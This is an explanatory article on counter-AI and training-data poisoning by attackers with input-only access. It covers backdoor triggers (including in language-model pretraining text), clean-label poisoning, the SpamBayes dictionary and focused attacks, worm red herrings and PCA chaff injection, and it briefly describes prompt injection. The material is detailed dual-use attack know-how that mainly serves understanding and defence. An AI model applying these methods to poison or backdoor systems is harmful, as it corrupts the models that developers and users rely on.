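# Counter-AI: how attackers with limited access can influence machine-learning systems through training data

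## What counter-AI means, and the attacker who controls only training inputs

Counter-AI is the practice of making an adversary's artificial-intelligence system fail or leak information. The term belongs to defence and security; academic computer scientists study most of the same attacks under the name adversarial machine learning. In some attacks, an intruder breaks into a system and copies a model or rewrites its code. Other attacks need no break-in. Developers build AI systems from material that outsiders produce, such as emails, photographs, network traffic and web pages. In data poisoning, an outsider plants or alters material that a developer is likely to collect, in order to change what a system learns. *Hacking AI*, a paper for policymakers from Georgetown University's CSET, reports that attackers can exploit some weaknesses of machine learning with little or no access to the victim's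 system, and that developers often cannot patch these weaknesses the way they patch ordinary software.

An "input-only attacker", as the term is used here, is a poisoner who can place some inputs where they will be collected for a training set. This person cannot choose the answers that go with those inputs, see or change the model, or access the system once it is in service.

### From training data to a working system

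To build a model that reads road signs for a car, developers collect photographs of signs, which are the inputs, and someone attaches a label to each one giving the correct answer, such as stop, yield, or 45 miles per hour. The model is a formula that turns a photograph into a guess using a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a computer runs the formula on the photographs, measures how far each guess is from the label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the total error. It repeats this many thousands of times.

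In symbols, let the training set D contain n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where x is an input and y its label. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a model with parameters θ, and ℓ for the loss, a number that grows with the error of a single guess. Training looks for

θ(D) = the θ that makes ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ) as small as possible.

In its plain form, this sum gives every pair the same weight, whoever supplied it. All inputs also share one set of parameters, so adjusting the parameters to fit one pair also changes the output for similar inputs. Developers rely on this because the car will meet signs that nobody photographed, but it also lets poisoners change the output on an input they never supplied.

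After training, the developers fix the parameters and deploy the model, which receives new inputs without labels and returns its guesses. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), bases much of its classification on the division between training and deployment. It also describes a case where the two overlap. Operators of industrial plants use learned detectors to spot cyberattacks, and they often retrain the detectors on signals recorded in service because a plant's normal readings drift over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of a corrupted sensor while this data is being recorded can teach the detector to miss a real attack later.

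### A word for attack and for defence

Nathan VanHoudnos and five colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute published a white paper in October 2024, *Counter AI: What Is It and What Can You Do About It?* The institute is a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that works for the US Department of Defense. When it announced a session with VanHoudnos on the subject, the institute equated counter AI with "AI offense" and said the reason to study it is that defenders have to understand offence first.

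PythiaCyber's *Is The Hottest Thing In AI Part Of Your Cybersecurity Process?* (2025), a blog post from a security consultancy, quotes at length from a Carnegie Mellon white paper on counter-AI, very probably the same one. The quoted passage describes three phases. The attacker first models the target, either by accessing the deployed system or by gathering enough information to build a proxy, a stand-in that probably has the same weaknesses. The attacker then "trains the data", adjusting it while holding the model constant, which is the reverse of how a developer trains a model. Finally, the attacker tests the result on several models held back for this phase, much as a developer tests a finished model on data held back from training.

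The model is constant in that description, which fits attacks on a finished system better than poisoning, because the purpose of poisoning is to change the model. A poisoner instead has to treat the training procedure as constant and predict what model that procedure will produce from honest and poisoned data together.

Other writers use the word for defence, and several use it both ways. PythiaCyber uses it both ways in a single post, which lists counter-AI, a few lines above the quotation, among the measures companies will use to resist deception by AI. *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Bastian, 2022), a slide presentation from the US Army Cyber Institute, sorts "counter-AI defenses" by the attack they resist, but one worked example lists an enemy's possible actions under the heading "Counter-AI Attacks". Bastian's general term for the attacks is adversarial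 AI.

A former official who led digital transformation at the CIA uses the term "counter-AI" more broadly. In The Cipher Brief's *Counter AI may be the most important AI battlefront*, she calls for a strategy with defensive, offensive and strategic parts. The offensive part consists of red teams, which attack their own side's systems to find faults, so the whole strategy is protective. By contrast, C4ISRNET's opinion piece *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025) calls for a doctrine of "AI counter measures" to weaken Chinese systems. The first measure it lists is polluting large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

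Counter-AI can also mean defending against attackers who use AI. Sant-Miller, in *Counter SI Defeats SI Adversaries*, describes how the consultancy Booz Allen tested decoys that delay AI-powered intruders in a network, which the company presents as counter AI. In *Counter-AI Offensive Tools and Techniques*, Payne, Friar and Smedley (2024) answered a question for a US defence information centre about products in support of "counter-artificial intelligence offensive tools and techniques". The wording is ambiguous and could refer to tools for attacking AI, but they took it to mean resisting attackers' AI tools and replied that AI defensive tools did this best.

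The institute's usage is the most practical for sorting attacks. It covers anything that makes an AI system fail or leak information, but excludes defense, which existing terms such as robustness and security already cover.

### Learn, do, reveal

A Software Engineering Institute training script (2023) divides attacks by whether the attacker makes a machine-learning system learn the wrong thing, do the wrong thing or reveal the wrong thing. The scheme comes from a 2021 paper on robust and secure AI by Barmer, Dzombak, Gaston and others. Poisoning is a "learn" attack. Evasion is a "do" attack, in which the attacker alters an input to a finished model so that the model gets it wrong. In the script's example, researchers added a faint computed noise pattern to a picture of a panda, and a classifier then labelled it a gibbon. "Reveal" attacks include model extraction, in which the attacker copies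 a private model by querying it and recording the answers, and model inversion, in which the attacker recovers information about the training data. In one inversion experiment, researchers refined random noise against a face-recognition model until the noise resembled a face, and human observers could link that face to the original person with better than 80% accuracy.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks along more dimensions: the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, the attacker's goal, and the attacker's capabilities and knowledge. The goals come from ordinary computer security. In an availability breakdown, users can no longer rely on the service. In an integrity violation, the system produces the outputs the attacker prefers. In a privacy compromise, the system reveals its training data or its own workings. The table compares the two schemes.

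| Aim (Software Engineering Institute) | Class (NIST) | Stage | Goal | Access needed | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the wrong thing | Indiscriminate poisoning | Training | Availability | Some training data; labels only in some versions | Little for crude attacks that flip labels; full or partial for computed ones |
| Learn the wrong thing | Targeted poisoning | Training | Integrity, on one input or a few | Some training data; labels only in some versions | Usually a model similar to the victim's |
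| Learn the wrong thing | Backdoor poisoning | Training, then deployment | Integrity, whenever a pattern appears; also privacy in generative systems | Some training data, and a way to get the pattern into later inputs | Little for a fixed patch with changed labels |
| Learn the wrong thing | Model poisoning | Training or supply chain | Availability or integrity | The parameters themselves | The model, in whole or part |
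| Do the wrong thing | Evasion | Deployment | Integrity | The input to the finished model; often queries as well | From full knowledge down to the answers to queries, or a stand-in model |
| Do or reveal the wrong thing | Prompt injection | Deployment | Availability, integrity, privacy or misuse | A way to put text in front of the model | No inside knowledge in many cases |
| Reveal the wrong thing | Privacy attacks on training data | Deployment | Privacy | Queries | Often little |
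| Reveal the wrong thing | Model extraction | Deployment | Privacy, of the model | Queries | Little |

Vassilev and colleagues classify model extraction as a privacy attack, although it need not involve personal data, because their field tends to use "privacy" for what traditional security calls confidentiality. The institute's script does not include prompt injection, an attack on generative systems, which produce text or images. In prompt injection, the attacker uses text to make a language model follow their instructions instead of its operator's. The attack falls under "do" if it makes the model act wrongly, and under "reveal" if it makes the model disclose information it should keep secret.

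Prompt injection is also easy to confuse with poisoning, since an attacker may plant the text for either on a web page. In poisoning, developers collect the page for training, so it alters the model's parameters and can affect every later conversation. In prompt injection, a chatbot that has already been trained fetches the page while answering a question. The parameters do not change, and the effect ends when the page drops out of the conversation.

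### What a poisoner can aim for

Poisoning attacks differ in the result the attacker wants, and each result can be stated exactly using the formula for training. Suppose the attacker adds a set of examples P to the honest data D. The developers then train on both sets together, written D ∪ P, and get the parameters θ(D ∪ P). The attacker wants a P that makes some score G, measured on the trained model, as low as possible.

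In indiscriminate poisoning, also called availability poisoning, the attacker wants to make the model worse in general. G is then the negative of the model's average loss on ordinary inputs, so more errors mean a lower score. Vassilev and colleagues point out that developers who monitor accuracy can detect a successful attack because accuracy will drop. Developers can also compare models trained with and without a suspicious example and discard the example if including it lowers accuracy.

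Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a chosen input and leaves the rest of its behavior alone. The attacker picks an input x*, say one particular photograph, and the answer a that they want the model to give for it. G is ℓ(f(x*; θ), a), the distance between the model's output on that photograph and the attacker's answer. The model may behave normally on a test set of ten thousand other photographs, which is one reason Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks notoriously hard to defend against. Subpopulation poisoning falls between the extremes, because the attacker targets all inputs that share certain features and leaves other inputs largely alone.

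A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Here G is the average of ℓ(f(x + trigger; θ), a) over many inputs x, because the attacker wants the same answer a for any input that contains the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first such attack to the 2017 BadNets experiments. In these, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they had chosen. After training, the classifier put any image with the patch into that class.

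In clean-label poisoning, every poisoned example carries the label an honest annotator would give it. The term describes an attack's method, so it can apply to attacks with any goal, including backdoors and attacks on a single photograph. The restriction matters most for targeted attacks, because an attacker who can write labels can teach the model the wrong answer for a chosen photograph by adding a few mislabeled copies of it. Research on targeted poisoning has therefore concentrated on attackers who cannot write labels. Vassilev and colleagues note that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors with changed labels, but consider it more realistic to assume that the attacker cannot control labels.

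### What the input-only attacker controls, lacks and knows

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities that someone attacking a predictive system might have. The input-only attacker's capabilities compare with that list as follows.

- Training data: the attacker adds examples, or alters examples that were the attacker's own to begin with. The amount, as a count or as a share of the whole, is the poisoning budget. The honest remainder stays out of reach.
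- Labels: the attacker has no control over them. NIST's term is "label limit", an odd item in a list of capabilities, since it names a restriction.
- Model: the attacker cannot set or edit parameters.
- Source code: the attacker cannot alter the training program or the libraries it uses.
- Inputs to the deployed system: the attacker has no guaranteed way to supply or change them.
- Queries: the attacker need not be able to put questions to the model. Where the system is a public service the attacker may ask like anyone else, but the position does not depend on it.

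An attacker's knowledge of a system is separate from their control over it. An outsider with no access may still know a great deal, because developers publish their models' designs, describe their training methods and name the public collections they draw data from. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box when the attacker knows next to nothing and can at most send queries, and gray-box when it falls in between. A typical gray-box attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters, or has data from the same distribution as the training data. Bastian classifies by access instead. He calls a model a "black box" if the adversary can query it, and a "hidden box" if the adversary has no direct access and can only make assumptions about how its owners trained it or how it behaves. The input-only attacker usually faces a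 hidden box. Bastian does not use these terms consistently, since later in the same document he calls an attack without any information about the deployed model a black-box attack.

An attacker without access to the target model can train a surrogate, the proxy in the Carnegie Mellon description, on similar data. The attacker uses it to find inputs that have the desired effect and counts on the effect carrying over to the target. Bastian tested this for evasion, with a ResNet50 face-matching network as the deployed system and a DenseNet121 network as the attacker's proxy. The two networks had different designs and learned from separate parts of the same collection of faces. Images altered using only the proxy substantially reduced the deployed network's performance over 100,000 pairs of pictures. However, both networks learned the same task from parts of one dataset, and a real outsider may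 also have to guess the task and the data.

Poison is harder to transfer from a surrogate to the victim's model than an altered picture is. Someone who evades a finished model needs the surrogate to resemble the model as it stands. A poisoner needs the surrogate to go through training in a similar way, despite different honest data beside the poison, different random starting values and perhaps different settings. Poisoning also takes more computation. In the formula, G depends on the poison only through θ(D ∪ P), so fully evaluating one candidate set means training a model from the beginning. Mathematicians call such a nested task a bilevel optimisation problem, and practical attacks rely on shortcuts. Transfer can still work, and according to Vassilev and colleagues it is the most popular way of producing availability poisoning when the attacker has only partial knowledge. They cite Demontis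 and others, who name two conditions for success, the victim model's inherent vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity.

The input-only attacker also has to act without feedback. Someone probing a face scanner can try again after a failure, but someone who posts doctored photographs may wait months for a developer to collect them, and may never learn whether they were collected, filtered out or had any effect on the model. Laboratory experiments avoid this uncertainty because the researchers poison the dataset and train the model themselves, so the resulting success rates apply only to poisoned data that has already reached the training set.

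Bastian describes a system in routine military use that meets these conditions. Analysts of foreign propaganda use language software to summarise large amounts of publicly available text and gauge the mood of populations. Anyone can write the text that the software is trained and run on. Bastian expects hostile activity to be hard to tell from normal traffic. He also thinks an adversary may find it difficult to build a proxy, because so little of the system is visible. Many systems that learn from the open internet are similarly easy to feed data to but hard to learn about.

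### Where the label comes from

When an attacker contributes inputs without labels, some process L must label them before ordinary training can use them. If the inputs are x′₁, …, x′ₘ, the poison that enters training is the set of pairs (x′₁, L(x′₁)), …, (x′ₘ, L(x′ₘ)), and the budget as a share is m/(n + m). The attacker cannot edit L but can choose inputs with L in mind. How well this works depends heavily on which of four label sources the victim uses.

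An honest annotator, who looks at each photograph and writes down what it shows, restricts the attacker most. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to mistake a particular stop sign for a speed-limit sign cannot submit pictures of stop signs labeled "45", because the annotator will label them "stop". The attacker can only submit pictures that will be labeled correctly but still mislead the model, such as pictures of speed-limit signs with alterations too faint for a person to notice. Clean-label attacks on image classifiers use this method. The attack works only to the extent that the model picks up something in the image that the annotator ignores.

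Many victims never pay an annotator and instead use a default rule that gives the same label to everything that arrives by a certain route or during a certain period. Bastian's example is a network monitor that builds a baseline of normal activity and raises an alert when later traffic departs from it. An adversary embeds variations in the traffic during the baseline period. The rule labels them normal because of when they arrived, without anyone checking that they are harmless, and the adversary later uses them to mask an attack. Bastian's remedy is to clean attacks out of the baseline before training, which replaces the rule with some judgement of the traffic itself.

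Writers often treat two meanings of "clean-label poisoning" as one, and the attack on the baseline fits only the first. Vassilev and colleagues define it as poisoning in which the adversary controls the examples but not their labels. The second meaning requires every label to be one an honest annotator would give, and a competent analyst would have marked some of this traffic as suspect. An input-only attacker can thus get wrong labels into the training set without writing any. A blunt labelling rule can greatly help such an attacker, and evidence from a system with a default rule is a weak guide to what the same attacker could do against careful human labelling.

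Automatic labelling tools fall between the annotator and the rule. Vassilev and colleagues mention services that collect suspicious files from the public and label them with antivirus signatures, patterns that identify known malware. Attackers can submit files freely but cannot set the labels. The labels are usually right for malware that the tool's makers have seen before, but may be wrong for a new program. An attacker can check this in advance by running the same antivirus product on their own computer.

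The third source is the model itself. In semi-supervised learning, developers have labels for only a small part of their data. A common technique is to train the model on that part, let it assign provisional labels to the rest, and continue training on the labels it assigns with confidence. L is then the current state of the model, which changes during training. A model that trains on one of its own errors becomes more confident in it, whereas an annotator would correct the mistake. An attacker can exploit this by leading the model from inputs it labels correctly towards an input it will label wrongly. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers changed the predictions of several semi-supervised methods on chosen inputs by poisoning a small fraction of the unlabelled data. Methods that group inputs without labels have a related weakness, and there are attacks on the grouping of malware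 and on the detection of unusual traffic.

Finally, the label can be part of the data. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text during pretraining, its first and largest training stage. (Strictly, it predicts the next token, which may be a word or a piece of one.) The sentence "The museum closes at six" provides the input "The" with the label "museum", the input "The museum" with the label "closes", and so on to "six". Nobody annotates the text, so whoever writes a thousand-word page also writes its roughly one thousand labels.

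An attacker who writes some of a language model's training text controls both the input and the label, whereas in a classifier's training set the victim assigns the label. Someone who wants the model to continue a certain phrase with a certain claim can publish the phrase followed by the claim, and each such passage is a training example with the label the attacker wants. Because no annotator assigns the label, the attacker doesn't need to make subtle alterations or steer the model gradually. Consistent with this, NIST's index lists clean-label poisoning and clean-label backdoors under predictive systems but not under generative systems, where the entries for data poisoning, targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning omit the "clean-label" qualifier. The attacker has similar control when developers train a model to connect web images with their captions, because the person who uploads an image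 can usually write its caption.

This freedom has limits. Developers filter web text before they use it, and a filter that removes a page also removes its labels. The attacker's page also competes with every honest page on the same subject, and it takes experiments to find out how many pages the attacker needs to prevail. After pretraining, developers turn the model into an assistant through post-training, often using example questions with answers written by their own staff or contractors. An outsider who gets a question into that collection again controls only the input, because an honest annotator writes the answer.

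### Who presents the trigger

Unlike models poisoned in other ways, a backdoored model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger. The attacker therefore gains nothing unless the trigger later reaches the deployed system. Vassilev and colleagues call backdoor attacks the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and testing data, meaning the inputs at deployment. Strictly speaking, an attacker who controls only training inputs lacks control of the testing data. If the attacker can never submit a picture to a closed archive, for example, a backdoor in the archive's image-sorting software may have no effect for years.

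The trigger can reach the deployed model in several ways. If the system accepts inputs from the public, as a chatbot or an email filter does, the attacker can submit the trigger as an ordinary user. The trigger may also be an object that someone can put in front of a sensor. In the Software Engineering Institute's traffic-sign example, a model trained on poisoned data mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the trigger is present. The attacker needs a way to place the trigger on the sign, but no connection to the car. Wenger and others, whom Vassilev and colleagues cite, poisoned face-recognition systems with sunglasses and earrings as triggers, which a person can wear past a camera without attracting attention. Innocent people may also supply the trigger. If it is a company's name or a common phrase, users of a language model will eventually type it without knowing what it does.

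Targeted poisoning avoids the difficulty when the attacker picks an input that the model will receive anyway, such as a photograph of a person who passes the camera every morning. Indiscriminate poisoning doesn't have this difficulty because it doesn't depend on any particular input.

Published success rates for backdoor attacks don't account for the difficulty of delivering the trigger. The rate is the share of trials in which the model gives the attacker's answer, and the researchers insert the trigger into the test inputs themselves. Outside the laboratory, an attacker's chance of success on a given occasion is the chance that the trigger arrives multiplied by the chance that the model then gives the attacker's answer. If the published rate is 90% and the trigger has a one in twenty chance of arriving, the attacker succeeds 4.5% of the time.

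Rare and common triggers each have drawbacks for the attacker. A rare pattern, such as a string of meaningless characters, is unlikely to come up when the developers test the model, so the backdoor has a good chance of surviving until deployment, but someone then has to put the pattern into the model's input deliberately. A common pattern will appear in inputs without anyone's help, but it will also appear in the developers' tests, where the odd behaviour may attract notice before deployment. Every correctly labelled training example that contains the pattern also trains the model towards the right answer, which weakens the backdoor.

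## Spam filters and network monitors: attackers who can only send traffic

An email filter that learns from its users' mail also learns from strangers, because anyone can send those users an email. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) tested how much damage a stranger could do this way to SpamBayes, an open-source filter with over 700,000 downloads at the time. In their scenario, an organisation filters all its users' mail and retrains the filter regularly, for example every week. The attacker can write anything in the body of a message but does not control the headers, and the organisation always labels the attacker's messages as spam when it retrains the filter.

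If a person sorts the training mail by hand, the attacker's messages are correctly labeled as spam. The attacker therefore can't teach the filter that advertisements are legitimate, but can fill spam with ordinary words so that the filter starts to block legitimate mail containing them. Nelson and colleagues give two motives. A spammer benefits if the filter blocks so much good mail that the user turns it off and sees all the spam, and a company competing for a contract benefits if a rival's bid never reaches the client.

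### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes splits each email into tokens, which are mostly words, and counts how many spam messages and how many legitimate messages ("ham") contain each one. Let N_S and N_H be the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) the numbers that contain the token w. The raw score of w is

P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w)).

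In other words, SpamBayes takes the share of spam that contains w and divides it by the sum of that share and the share of ham that contains w. A token found only in ham scores 0, and a token found only in spam scores 1. Because this score is unreliable for a token that has turned up only once or twice, SpamBayes pulls it towards a starting value x:

f(w) = (s · x + N(w) · P(w)) / (s + N(w)).

N(w) is the number of training messages that contain w, and s sets the strength of the pull.

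Suppose s = 1, x = 0.5, and the training set holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages. The attacker sends 101 messages, each containing all four words in the table below, which raises N_S to 5,101. The word counts are invented for illustration.

| Word | Ham messages with the word | Spam messages with the word, before and after | f(w) before | f(w) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meeting | 500 | 50, then 151 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
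| scaffolding | 20 | 1, then 102 | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| subcontractor | 20 | 1, then 102 | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| Hartwell (a surname new to the filter) | 0 | 0, then 101 | 0.50 | 0.995 |

For "scaffolding", the share of spam containing the word rises from 0.02% to 2%, while the share of ham stays at 0.4%. The raw score therefore rises from 0.0002/(0.0002 + 0.004) ≈ 0.05 to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.004) ≈ 0.83. The score of "meeting" moves much less because 500 honest messages contain the word. The attack does most of its damage through words that are rare in the training mail, as names and technical terms often are.

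To score a whole message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 tokens with scores furthest from 0.5, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them using Fisher's method, a statistical procedure for pooling independent pieces of evidence:

I = (1 + H − S)/2, where H = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 · the sum of ln f(w)).

Here n is the number of tokens used, and χ²₂ₙ is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. S is the same expression with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w). High token scores push H towards 1 and S towards 0. By default, the filter labels a message ham if I is at most 0.15, spam if I is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise.

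An example is a short legitimate email made up of the four words in the table. Before the attack, the surname is neutral, so the filter leaves it out of the calculation. The other three words give H ≈ 0.02 and S ≈ 1.00, so I ≈ 0.01 and the email reaches the inbox. After the attack, all four words count, giving H ≈ 0.88 and S ≈ 0.02. I rises to about 0.93, and the same email goes to the spam folder.

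### Blocking everything, or blocking one message

Adding a word to an attack message does not change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers I, the overall spam score of a message. The attacker's best strategy is therefore to include every word that the victim's future mail might contain. An attacker who knows only the victim's language can send a whole dictionary, while one who can guess the contents of an expected message needs only the words in that message.

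Nelson and colleagues tested the dictionary attack on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on email from the company Enron. One version used the 98,568 words of a spelling dictionary. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and was more effective because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training mail, the Usenet version made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate messages. At that point, the researchers judged, most users would gain nothing from the filter.

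The 1% figure understates the attacker's contribution. Nelson and colleagues point out that at 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the original mail, so the attacker had written roughly 86% of the text. SpamBayes counts how many messages contain a word, regardless of their length, so an attacker can raise the scores of 90,000 words with one email. A defender could limit message length, but Nelson and colleagues say that attackers could adjust to checks on size or word distribution, a possibility they did not explore further.

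In the focused attack, the attacker wants to block one expected message. To block a rival's bid, for example, the attacker would send messages containing the names of the rival company, its products and its employees. Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate emails at random as targets and simulated an attacker who guesses each word of the target with a fixed probability. They used a mailbox of 5,000 messages and sent 300 attack messages, equal to 6% of the mailbox (their text misstates it as 16%). When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the SpamBayes filter reclassified 60% of the targets as spam or unsure. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, it misclassified the target 32% of the time. These percentages are rough because there were only 20 targets.

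The focused attack needed at least as many messages as the dictionary attack in these tests, but its messages can be short. Most other mail also still arrives, so the victim has little reason to suspect the filter. The attacker doesn't have to send anything after training, because the rival sends the bid.

### Rejecting messages that do harm

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which measures the effect of each message before the filter learns from it. The defender draws a training set of 20 messages and a validation set of 50 from existing mail, then trains one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the suspect message. The harm is the number of extra mistakes the second filter makes on the validation set. The defender repeats this five times with fresh samples and discards the suspect message if the average harm is large.

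RONI caught every dictionary message in the test and rejected no ordinary spam. Training on a dictionary message reduced the number of ham messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while the worst of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by 4.4, so a simple cut-off between the two numbers could separate them. The tests were small, and Nelson and colleagues call them preliminary.

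RONI failed against the focused attack. A message full of a rival's product names has little effect on how the filter classifies 50 old emails that never mention those products. The attack targets an email that has not arrived yet, so the defender has no copy to test. An organisation could add sample bids to its validation set, but it would first have to guess which messages an attacker wanted to block.

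The second defence adjusts the thresholds for ham and spam after each round of training. A dictionary attack raises the scores of all mail, so spam may still score higher than ham. With adjusted thresholds, SpamBayes no longer put ham in the spam folder, but it marked almost all spam as unsure even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the mail. Users would have had to sort that mail themselves.

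Some real mail looks like these attacks. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) reproduces four emails that advertise nothing. Three consist largely of rare words, and the fourth has fewer rare words and more repetition. Training a filter on such messages would probably turn their rare words into signs of spam. The resemblance does not establish what the senders intended, and Nelson suggests the repetition may have been a way around rules that block messages with too many unique words.

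### Gmail's attackers supplied the labels

An attacker whose mail is always labelled as spam can get good mail blocked, but has no direct way to get spam accepted. Nelson and colleagues expected attack messages labelled as ham (legitimate mail) to be more powerful, because they could put spam in the inbox. Gmail users can supply that label by reporting a message as "not spam". Bursztein (2018) reports in *Attacks against machine learning*, an account of Google's anti-abuse work, that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly did this in bulk. Google counted at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

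These spammers controlled both the message and its label, which gave them more control than the SpamBayes attacker had. Their campaigns are evidence that criminals try to poison deployed filters, but they do not show that someone who can only send mail would succeed. Bursztein does not say how much the campaigns changed Gmail's filter. That filter was also a harder target than SpamBayes because Google combined a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep-learning classifier and other methods. The 36% error rate comes from a filter with a single learner.

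Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply. He also suggests comparing each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic, and refusing to release a classifier that makes mistakes on a "golden" set of known attacks and normal content. A golden set should expose a dictionary attack, which makes the filter misclassify ordinary mail of all kinds. But like RONI, it will miss a focused attack unless it includes a message similar to the target.

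### Worms that carry misleading evidence

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine by exploiting a software flaw. In the mid-2000s, researchers built systems that collected samples of a new worm from network traffic and derived a signature, a set of byte strings that a network filter could use to block the worm. One system, Polygraph, was designed for worms that scramble most of their content with each copy. Some bytes have to stay the same because the worm needs them to exploit the flaw. Polygraph's conjunction learner looks for these bytes by keeping only the strings that occur in every sample.

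In *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) showed that an attacker who writes a worm can mislead this learner even if every label is correct. They assumed that a closely monitored machine identifies each worm sample by observing it take over the software, which keeps harmless traffic out of the worm pool. But the attacker still chooses every byte that the software flaw does not determine, and can fill those bytes with red herrings, strings that have no function in the attack.

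In the randomised version, the author picks α such strings and includes each one in each copy with probability p. After s samples, about α·pˢ of the strings will have appeared in every sample by chance, and the learner adds them to the signature. A later copy escapes if it lacks any one of them, so the expected share of copies that the signature misses is

F(s) = 1 − p^(α·pˢ).

With 400 strings, p = 0.995 and 100 samples, pˢ is about 0.61, which leaves about 242 useless strings in the signature. A new copy contains all of them with probability 0.995²⁴², or about 0.30, so the signature misses about 70% of new copies. Newsome and colleagues tested the formula with a real exploit against a web server, and the results matched.

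In the dropped version, every early copy contains all 400 strings. Once a signature is in use, the author leaves out one string, and the signature misses every new copy until the learner collects a sample without that string and issues an update. The author then leaves out another. This does more damage than the randomised version but, unlike that version, requires the author to find out when each new signature comes into use, and an input-only attacker may not get that feedback.

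Newsome and colleagues modelled the spread of such a worm among a million vulnerable machines, with the learner watching 1,000 internet addresses. Between samples, a worm that scans addresses at random infects about one in a thousand of the vulnerable machines it has not yet reached. If the worm has no red herrings, Polygraph needs five samples, by which time the worm has infected 4,990 machines, or about 0.5%. Against the version that drops its red herrings, the signature is useless until the 400th sample. By then the worm has infected 330,000 machines, or 33% (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰). The randomised version with p = 0.999 infects 305,000. The model favours the defender because it assumes that every updated signature reaches all machines instantly.

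These attacks worked because the conjunction learner puts every shared string in the signature, even unnecessary ones. Hamsa, a later system, stops adding strings once the signature produces few enough false alarms. With the same 400 strings, p = 0.995 and 100 samples, it missed only 5% of new copies. Newsome and colleagues also recommend monitoring the attacked software to find which bytes cause the break-in, since a red herring doesn't affect whether the software fails.

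Polygraph also had a learner that weighed strings by probability, much as a spam filter does. Neither kind of red herring worked against it, but Newsome and colleagues found another way to mislead it. The worm's author chooses strings that occur together in a small fraction of legitimate traffic and puts some of them in each copy of the worm. Legitimate traffic with the full set can then look more like the worm than the worm itself does. The defender has to block that traffic or let every copy of the worm through, and collecting more samples does not help. Newsome and colleagues suggest that a spammer could do the same with phrases from job offer letters, which is similar to the focused attack that Nelson and colleagues later tested on SpamBayes.

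### Moving a monitor's idea of normal

Operators train an anomaly detector on traffic they assume is normal, as with Bastian's network baseline, so an attacker's traffic is labelled normal unless something flags it. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, measured what this lets an attacker do, using data from Abilene, a US research network with 12 hubs.

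The detector looks for unusual traffic volumes, such as those in a denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with traffic. Every five minutes, it measures the volume on each of 54 links, which gives a point in 54-dimensional space. Traffic on many links rises and falls together, so the points lie close to a space with far fewer dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. The detector treats the space spanned by the first four directions as normal. It splits each new measurement y into a part inside that space and a remainder r, and raises an alarm if the squared length of r, ‖r‖², exceeds a threshold.

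An attacker who plans to flood a victim along some route spends the training week sending extra traffic, called chaff, in uneven amounts along the same route. This adds variance there, and because PCA picks the directions of greatest variance, those directions shift towards that route. When the flood comes the following week, more of it falls inside the "normal" space and the remainder is smaller. This attack requires more access than an email account, such as control of machines that feed traffic into a hub or of a router inside it.

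Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of simulated floods. The more effective of the two poisoning methods tested in 2008 added the most chaff when traffic was already heavy, so the attacker had to know the traffic on the link where the chaff entered. Adding 4% to the average traffic along the route doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. The follow-up, *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), also tested an attacker who knew present and future traffic on every link and could add chaff anywhere. With 10% extra traffic, that attacker raised the miss rate to 38%. Rubinstein and colleagues call these powers unrealistic and included them to find the limits of the method.

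A sudden burst of chaff may set off an alarm. Operators typically retrained this kind of detector every week, after removing any traffic it had flagged, so an attacker could start with a little chaff and add more each week. Chaff that escapes detection one week becomes training data for the next week's detector, which then tolerates slightly more. Rubinstein and colleagues reported in 2008 that increasing the volume by 5% a week gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. Nelson compared weekly growth rates from 1% to 15%. Growth of 5% or 15% raised the miss rate considerably within a few weeks, while slower growth took many weeks but was harder to notice.

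Rubinstein and colleagues tested the slow attack in their 2009 paper on simulated traffic with a stable weekly pattern, because the real Abilene traffic changed so much over six months that the detector did not work consistently from week to week, even without an attacker. They argue that stable traffic should be easier for the detector, so its failure there is strong evidence against it. On a real network, ordinary changes in traffic could help hide the attacker's changes, but they could also undo some of the poisoning.

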